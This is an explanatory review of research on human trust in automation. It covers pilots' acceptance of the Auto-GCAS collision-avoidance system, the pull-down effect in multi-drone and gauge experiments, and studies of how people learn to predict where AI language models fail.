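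The aircraft then rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 G, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that this happens when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. The pilot gets the controls back once the danger has passed.

Earlier designers had used height above the ground as the trigger. But an aircraft sinking at 50 metres a second loses 75 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one diving at 200 metres a second loses 300. A trigger height high enough for the dive would interrupt the slower descent far too early.

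*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flights in which test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at their own comfort threshold and rated their anxiety. The engineers used the results to find how late the system had to start a recovery for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The design had three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the collision. Preventing crashes came last because pilots can switch the system off, and would do so if it endangered or annoyed them.

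### Why pilots resisted it

Pilots met the automatic ground collision avoidance system with "fierce resistance", according to the slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Development had begun by 1983, but the Air Force did not put the system into service until September 2014.

Pilots' main worry was that the automatic ground collision avoidance system would take over when nothing was wrong. Because the system is rarely needed, even infrequent needless activations could outnumber its saves. If, hypothetically, it saved an aircraft once in 100,000 flights and activated needlessly once in 1,000, pilots would experience 100 needless activations for every save, and most would know the system only as something that interferes with their flying.

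Other objections had more to do with pilots' beliefs about themselves. Koltai and colleagues heard the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", and some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash. Several test pilots said that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. A pilot can therefore understand the system accurately and still reject it because they misjudge their own ability.

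As Lee and See had expected, gossip influenced trust before most pilots had any contact with Auto-GCAS. One rumour held that the system didn't work because an aircraft had crashed, but that aircraft did not have Auto-GCAS. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used something else with a similar name.

### What changed test pilots' minds

The two papers by Koltai and Lyons draw on the same study of 15 test pilots, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers watched test missions, gave the pilots questionnaires and interviewed them. The pilots had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of 2.5 years.

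Eleven of them marked their trust on a graph, once for when they first encountered the system and once for the present. The graph plotted trust against how capable they thought the system was, and a diagonal line showed where the two matched. Most marked their initial trust below the line and their present trust closer to it, but still slightly below. They described this remaining scepticism as part of their training.

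The results are better evidence that trust rose with experience than that it ended at the right level. The graph compares trust with the capability that pilots *perceived*, so someone who greatly overrated the system and trusted it accordingly would land exactly on the line and look well calibrated. The pilots also had to remember how they had felt at the start.

According to Lyons and colleagues, the biggest influence on the pilots' trust was that the system avoided false alarms. Seeing it work also mattered. Air Combat Command reports that testers flew 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure is about 3/*n*, which here is about one in 560. The real uncertainty is larger because many recoveries took place on the same flights and testers chose the conditions.

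The system's behaviour was also easy to predict. It rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up hard, as pilots learn to do themselves, so they did not need a new mental model of the manoeuvre. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display show when the recovery is coming by moving towards each other and meeting as it begins.

These arrowheads help a pilot anticipate the recovery or pull up first, but they also show how close to the ground the pilot can fly before the system activates. Most pilots who tested the system during development wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

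Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would affect their flying, and one reported being more comfortable at low altitude. Koltai and colleagues worried that a pilot who believed the system would always prevent a crash might use it as a combat tool.

That belief would be wrong. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before, so even if they succeeded, about one in 50 would still occur. The 98% figure is the share of past accidents the design covers, while the 1,670 test recoveries show how well the system worked in the situations testers tried. A pilot who confuses the two may expect protection in situations the system was not built for. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it presumably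 cannot protect a pilot from an obstacle missing from that database.

Test pilots are also unusual because they had helped to develop Auto-GCAS, and most of them strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers. Some had trusted the system more before flying with it because they respected the people who built it. Squadron pilots do not usually know the engineers, so they have to rely on other evidence.

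### Beliefs in operational squadrons

When the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) entered service, researchers planned to follow pilots' trust in it for four years. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists visits to air bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, along with a large survey. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year.

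Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots online for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*. They linked trust to the situation, the pilots' characteristics and what the pilots had learned about the system. Pilots with high expectations of machines in general also tended to trust the system more, as Lyons and Guznov found among F-16 pilots. A single survey cannot show whether the expectations or the trust came first, or how any one pilot's beliefs changed.

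By then pilots had success stories to tell as well as rumours. The system got credit for its first save in early 2015, over Syria, and for its fourth by May 2016. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a published head-up display video in which the system recovers an aircraft whose pilot has blacked out. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) reports on a trainee from an allied air force who survived a similar blackout and later met the system's testers. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the total saved as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

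Such stories probably work well because they counter the objection that good pilots don't need help, since even a good pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn. Test pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology when it was presented by a fellow pilot rather than a manager or engineer. But a save shows only that the system can work, not how often it fails or what it cannot do, so a squadron that hears only about saves could come to trust it too much.

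Lyons, Ho and colleagues also found that novice and experienced Air Force pilots trusted Auto-GCAS equally, but novices showed more potential for complacency. This measure was based on how pilots described their own tendencies, not on how they flew. Still, it suggests that pilots can trust a system equally but plan to depend on it to different degrees. Experienced pilots may have firmer habits from years of flying without Auto-GCAS, or may be less willing to admit that they would relax.

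Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the younger "Nintendo" generation would accept automation more readily than older pilots who had learned to fly by feel. The comparison of trust does not support that prediction, although flying experience is not the same as age.

### When one failure lowers trust in other machines

Experience with one machine may also change what pilots think of the next. In the pull-down effect, one unreliable part of a system lowers people's trust in the reliable parts. Researchers contrast component-specific trust, in which people judge each part by its own record, with system-wide trust, in which they form one opinion of the whole.

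In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while following a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid that advised whether something was wrong, and participants could accept or ignore the advice. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. When one aid was unreliable, people also depended less on the reliable one. Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system.

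With only two aids, an unreliable one makes up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, with three perfect aids for each imperfect one, and the effect remained. More information and feedback improved people's overall performance but did not remove the effect in most conditions.

*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment with eight gauges in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. Distrust of the faulty aid spread to the perfect ones, and it spread more when the faulty aid gave false alarms than when it missed problems. Needless activations in a cockpit could also make pilots doubt other equipment, which may be one more reason to avoid them.

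The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) asked 94 people to picture a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in other equipment, such as the autopilot and landing gear. In a second survey, 120 people imagined a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light lowered trust in equipment such as the brakes and cruise control.

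The main statistical test in each survey combined the broken device with the four working ones, so it does not show how much of the lost trust spread to the working devices. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the working devices, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between people. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss.

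### When it makes sense to distrust the others

A pull-down effect is not always a mistake, because machines of the same type may share a fault. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that a type of drone has a software flaw. If it does, each drone goes wrong on 25% of missions, and if it doesn't, each goes wrong on 2%. One drone then goes wrong. By Bayes' rule:

P(flaw, given an error) = (0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.58

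The pilot should now expect more trouble from a second drone of the same type, even though that drone has done nothing wrong.

| What the pilot knows | Expected chance that the second drone goes wrong on its next mission |
|---|---|
| Nothing has happened yet | 4% |
| The first drone has gone wrong | 15% |
| The second drone has since flown ten missions without error | 4% |

Some distrust is therefore reasonable at first, but it should fade as the second drone builds a good record. The passengers who imagined a faulty oxygen system had no such record for the landing gear, so it is hard to call their caution an error. The people in the gauge experiments could watch the perfect aids work, so their distrust is harder to justify.

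The example also shows that after a failure, a pilot needs to know whether the cause could affect other drones. If mechanics find damage that affects only the first drone, the pilot has no reason to doubt the second.

### Fighter pilots and four drones

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues tested the effect on 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment and its results. The research team's slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper), give more of the procedure.

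Each pilot flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator with four drones. In two missions every drone worked perfectly. In the other four, one drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the problem, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack an important target on the ground, then rated trust and mental workload.

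Each pilot judged 24 drones: four faulty ones, 12 reliable ones that flew beside a faulty drone, and eight in missions without errors. If distrust spread from faulty drones to the reliable ones beside them, pilots should have trusted the 12 less than the eight, but the researchers found no significant difference. Pilots did distinguish the faulty drones from the reliable ones, and they reported a higher workload from dealing with the faulty ones.

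The team had also tried to make the drones easier to tell apart. In some missions all four had the same name, either "SNAKE" or "LION", and in others two had each name, with suggested differences in ability. A pilot who suspected a shared flaw might have trusted the other SNAKEs less than the LIONs after a SNAKE went wrong. But the names made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that this was surprising and that the missions may have given pilots too little reason to care which type they used.

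With 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of each pilot's average ratings would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Taking several ratings from each pilot makes the averages steadier but does not add pilots. Lyons also stressed that this was one small study that others need to repeat.

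### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Gauge experiments | Fighter-pilot experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly university students | 13 experienced fighter pilots |
| Machines | Two to eight advisory aids | Four drones |
| What went wrong | Repeated false alarms or missed problems | One drone lagged, then corrected itself |
| How people could identify the faulty machine | Experience with each aid, sometimes with added information or feedback | They saw it lag or heard about it over the headset |
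| Trust in the reliable machines | Fell | No significant fall |

The researchers favour expertise as the explanation. Fighter pilots regularly judge several aircraft at once, and may be used to blaming only the one that is out of place. But no novices flew the same missions, so the experiment cannot show that expertise made the difference. Pilots might respond like the students if they had to monitor eight gauges.

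The realistic setting may also have helped, because drones in formation occupy different places and move separately, whereas gauges on a panel look like parts of one instrument. Every pilot also learned which drone had failed. That cannot be the whole explanation, since clear information did not remove the effect in most of Rice and Geels's conditions, but watching a drone fall behind may be more convincing than reading that one aid is less reliable than another.

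The kind of error may matter as much as any of these. A short lag that corrects itself is a mild failure and gives little reason to suspect that the next drone will miss its target. Nobody knows whether the same pilots would have kept trusting the other drones if one had attacked the wrong vehicle.

The life-support students checked only the function that had failed, which shows that people without flying experience can also keep a problem with one function separate from the others. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describes it as unresolved whether drivers do the same with a system such as adaptive cruise control and the other automation in the same car.

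### What pilots expect of uncrewed wingmen

The drones in the simulator represent collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. While the idea was still at an early stage, interviewers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about their biggest doubts about an autonomous wingman. The interviewers also asked about an automatic system to prevent midair collisions.

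As with Auto-GCAS, the pilots' main concern about the collision system was that it would interfere. They often need to fly very close to other aircraft, for example to check a colleague's jet for damage. They had broader doubts about the wingman, expecting it to add to their workload, questioning its reliability and disliking the lack of a human decision-maker in its cockpit. Some doubted that it could adapt to unexpected situations, or feared that it might be hacked or fly into their aircraft. The pilots also saw benefits, such as sending the drone to attack dangerous targets in place of a person.

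Some of the pilots spoke well of Auto-GCAS in the same interviews. They still had doubts about other automatic systems, and those doubts were specific to what each new machine would do. But the interviewers did not compare pilots who had used Auto-GCAS with similar pilots who hadn't, so the answers do not show whether using it made anyone more open to a robot wingman.

After the interviews, a specialist showed pilots a test video in which the air-collision avoidance system worked during a close, high-speed pass. The interviewers thought the pilots' trust rose almost immediately, though they did not measure it. They recommended showing failures as well as successes, because a film of one successful pass could make people overconfident.

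Pilots in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human-AI teaming* pictured an AI teammate in two different ways, as an immature learner that could not bear moral responsibility and as a machine whose reasoning might be too complex to follow. They would probably lose trust in it over unethical actions once they felt it had matured. To regain that trust, they would want to understand its reasoning and hear that it was improving. The pilots were describing an imagined teammate, and experience with a real one might change their expectations.

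In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, says the Navy's pilots must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. This is one officer's opinion, and the goal is questionable. A drone may be better than a person at holding formation and worse at recognising a civilian aircraft, so pilots should not trust the two equally on every task.

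An ethics article, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, warns that a pilot in a hurry might trust a drone too much. If the drone's software quickly produced a list of targets, the pilot might not notice that it had wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat. The warning is based on research on automation bias, not on a finding about pilots with drones.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers how pilots should divide their attention, since they will have to monitor an autonomous system for safety while doing the other tasks it was meant to free them for. In the drone simulation, pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload from it. Trusting a drone may have let them watch it less closely, or they may have come to trust a drone more because it gave them less work.

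*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes exposing pilots to false alarms, missed detections, lost communications and conflicting recommendations during training. Midwood also wants experiments to test both how much pilots trust the system and whether they can predict what it will do. These experiments would measure whether a pilot who trusts a machine also knows when it will fail, which the Auto-GCAS and drone studies mostly did not measure. No data from pilots support the proposal yet.

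## Predicting where an AI model will fail

Researchers have already run prediction tests like those Midwood proposes for pilots, but with AI models that answer questions or give advice, because it is easy to ask someone whether a model will get the next case right and then check. Most of these models are learned systems, which engineers train on large amounts of data instead of writing their rules by hand. Even the developers of a learned system have to test it to find out where it fails, so a briefing can't describe its failures in one line, as it could the reconnaissance aircraft's seven-target rule.

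People's general beliefs about machines work less well for learned systems, which can fail at tasks people find easy. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that speak dozens of languages but miscount the letters in a common word. Models have improved a lot since that became a standard example, but their abilities are still uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, found that the best models had surpassed human experts on many well-specified tasks but were still less reliable than people over long ones. Someone who sees a model do one difficult thing may assume it is good at everything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this inference a fallacy of composition.

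Mission-specific mental models are also hard to get right. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the flaws of AI systems are often local and hard to see, so users have to discover where a system is reliable. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. An update can move a system's weak spots, so even a user who has found them may have to start again.

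### Which errors people can learn

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. An operator's mental model includes a second line, between the cases where the operator would trust the AI and those where they wouldn't. Where the two lines differ, the operator either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. The operator and the AI may also have different information about a case. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medicine, while the AI has only the medical records.

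The researchers tested which boundaries people can learn. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that gave the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers chose at random what counted as a defect, so workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

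Workers learned with practice when Marvin would fail if the pattern was simple. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds mostly rejected its advice on both. Workers scored lower when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also scored lower when the objects had more features.

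Random errors made it harder for workers to learn where Marvin would fail. They still improved over time when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of one kind of object and never on anything else. But when it failed on 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

The payments may explain part of this result. If Marvin is right 85% of the time on ordinary objects, accepting its advice earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it is always right. Some workers may have learned the boundary but seen little reason to risk losing 16 cents. The study also had only 25 workers per condition before the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

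Random errors matter more now that people use AI agents for tasks with many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that an agent's success depends on the particular run as well as the task. The paper is about software that predicts failures, but people who supervise agents have the same difficulty. An agent may fail at a task one day and succeed the next, so knowing the kind of task is not enough to predict the result.

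### When an update moves the errors

An example shows how a better AI can make a team worse. Suppose an AI handles 100 cases and gets only the 20 night images wrong. The operator knows this, does the night images by hand and gets 18 right, so the team scores 80 + 18 = 98.

An update then halves the number of errors to ten, but they are all on images with snow, which the old version handled well. The operator still does the 20 night images by hand and accepts the AI's answers on the other 80. The team gets 18 of the night images and 70 of the others right, so it scores 88, while the AI alone would have scored 90.

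The table compares this with an update that corrects half the old errors and adds no new ones. It assumes the operator always gets 90% right by hand.

| | AI alone | Team, if the operator keeps the old habit | Team, if the operator knows exactly where the AI now fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: fails on 20 night images | 80 | 98 | 98 |
| Update that fails on ten snow images | 90 | 88 | 99 |
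| Update that fails on ten night images | 90 | 98 | 99 |

The operator may take a long time to notice the problem. If they kept checking night images, they would see that the AI now gets all of them right, which suggests that the update was a complete success. They would learn about the problem with snow only if somebody checked an image that the operator had accepted.

In another 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues also found that updating to a more accurate AI could reduce a team's performance. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 70 out of 80, or 88%, for the update that fails on snow and 100% for the other. Both updates are equally accurate, so a developer could not choose between them by accuracy alone.

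### What people expect from a few answers

People tend to expect a model to be good at everything before they have seen it do much. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. The third of workers who never saw the real scores expected, on average, a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0.

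The other participants saw the real scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AI models that did about as well as the human partners on each topic, so accurate estimates would have been about the same for both. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human partners.

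Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They fitted one model in which people credited their partner with a single overall ability, and another with a separate ability for each topic. The second model predicted people's later estimates better, so people had noticed some of their partner's strengths and weaknesses. But they expected abilities on different topics to be much more closely correlated in an AI than in a person, although the real scores showed no such difference. People with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates on all four topics, even the two on which their first guesses had been too low. Their general belief that an AI is about equally good at everything seems to have kept them from learning where their partner was weak.

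Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate if they wanted to. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. They were more likely to do so after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% in a statistical model fitted to the survey.

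Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the same paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may give it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the model would get 200 of 300 right, or 67%. A user of the weaker model would give it only arithmetic, and it would answer every question correctly.

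Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, but lowest (0.379) for a user who needs to be 99% sure. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how strongly people believe a model will be right on questions it gets wrong. By a rough calculation, that belief averaged a little over 60% for both models and was about two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The researchers also estimated these beliefs from their survey instead of asking people about each model. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but a gap this small is weak evidence for that.

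MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports that participants were much better at this kind of inference when a person had given the answers. This is probably because people judge a model by what humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on those problems. Difficulty influenced their predictions about half as much as it influenced those of the 222 participants who predicted another person's answers. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved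 an easy one.

### Judging one answer at a time

Operators often see an AI's answer and have to decide whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was correct. Across the experiments, 301 people judged 40 questions each. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

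The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones when the model gave its usual explanations. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
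| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the two models tested on multiple-choice questions got only 50% and 55% right. Someone who roughly knew the models' usual accuracy would therefore have guessed too high.

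The models in all these studies are old by late 2026, so their scores are out of date. People's habits of inference may change more slowly, but millions have used chatbots since then and may now have different expectations. Experience with AI does not guarantee better predictions, since people with AI experience had misconceptions of their own in the aircraft study. Researchers are still developing tests of this kind, such as one for speech translation in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 survey with the latest models, or a similar test of how well people predict the failures of AI agents.

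### Does it matter which tasks the AI gets wrong?

If people judge AI by human standards, a failure on an easy task should put them off more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to a more complicated arrangement of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

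| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate people had seen. Bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's record alone would imply a fall of 20 cents. People may also have bid cautiously because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and could lose money. But they still seem to have adjusted their bids too little to the success rate they had seen.

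Whether people had seen the tool fail on simple or complex diagrams made little difference to their bids. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The bids measure reliance, so they do not show whether people had learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux did find that the kind of error affected whether people chose to use a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.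 Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the humanlike mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because an AI's pattern of failures can be clear to people even when it isn't what they expect. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. Failures on the simplest diagrams were unexpected but easy to recognise as a pattern. The parents saw strange misunderstandings with no obvious pattern, so they could not tell which questions were safe to ask. This explanation came after the diagram experiment, and to test it, researchers would need to vary how easy a pattern is to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that little earlier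 research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### What helps people predict errors

A model could state how confident it is. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates of the models' accuracy changed accordingly. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. This is evidence of better prediction, but the researchers selected these responses afterwards and did not test people using a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

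Longer explanations, by contrast, made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read long explanations scored 0.54 on this, compared with 0.57 for people who saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty. Rismani and colleagues similarly found that a longer video about a writing assistant led to more errors in people's letters.

A model's stated confidence helps a user find its errors only if the model's underlying confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which answers are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from this which answers to check. In one practical case in the paper, cutting the error rate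 from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant losing more than half of the correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would receive fewer than 38 of the 75 correct ones, along with about two errors.

Models can also misjudge their chances before they start a task. In a test with 1,140 programming tasks, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate, though most could predict to some extent which tasks they would solve. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that AI systems may fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. An operator who relies on a system's stated confidence would then have no warning of the failure.

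*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were taught a language model's failure patterns became better at anticipating its errors, but it found no improvement in how accurate the person and the model were together.

One reason may be that people can't always do better than the model, even when they know it is weak. If a model gets 60% of law questions right and the user would get 50%, the user should still accept its answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Teaching people where a model fails should help more when they can do the task themselves, as the operator with the night images could, or can pass it to someone who can.

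People also have to recognise when a failure pattern applies. According to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, people's predictions improved in ten subject areas after training and got worse in four. The training had mentioned nine of the ten by name, so it may have worked best when people could match a question to a description almost word for word. Trainers also need to know the patterns, and automated methods for finding them had mixed results.

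How an AI is presented can affect what people learn from its record. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly choose whether an AI or a person should attempt a maths problem, and told them the result each time. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. For half the participants, the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers. For the others, it was a "black box" with no human features. After 60 choices, participants made a final decision about when to use the AI. The best decision was to use it only for hard problems, which 73% of the black-box group chose, compared with 55% of the other group.

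That is an improvement in decisions as well as trust, though the researchers did not measure whether the black-box group could predict individual answers any better. Participants also had little incentive to choose well. Over ten problems of each kind, using the AI for everything would give an expected 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

Backward-compatible updates prevent people's existing predictions from becoming wrong, but don't improve them. Developers can train a new version to avoid errors on cases the old one got right, and Bansal and colleagues think this can be worth a slight loss of accuracy. This is easiest for a system with one job, such as sorting images, because the developer can keep a large set of old cases to test it on. People use a general-purpose model for far more tasks than its developer can test, so an update may still introduce errors in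 work that some users had good reason to trust it with.
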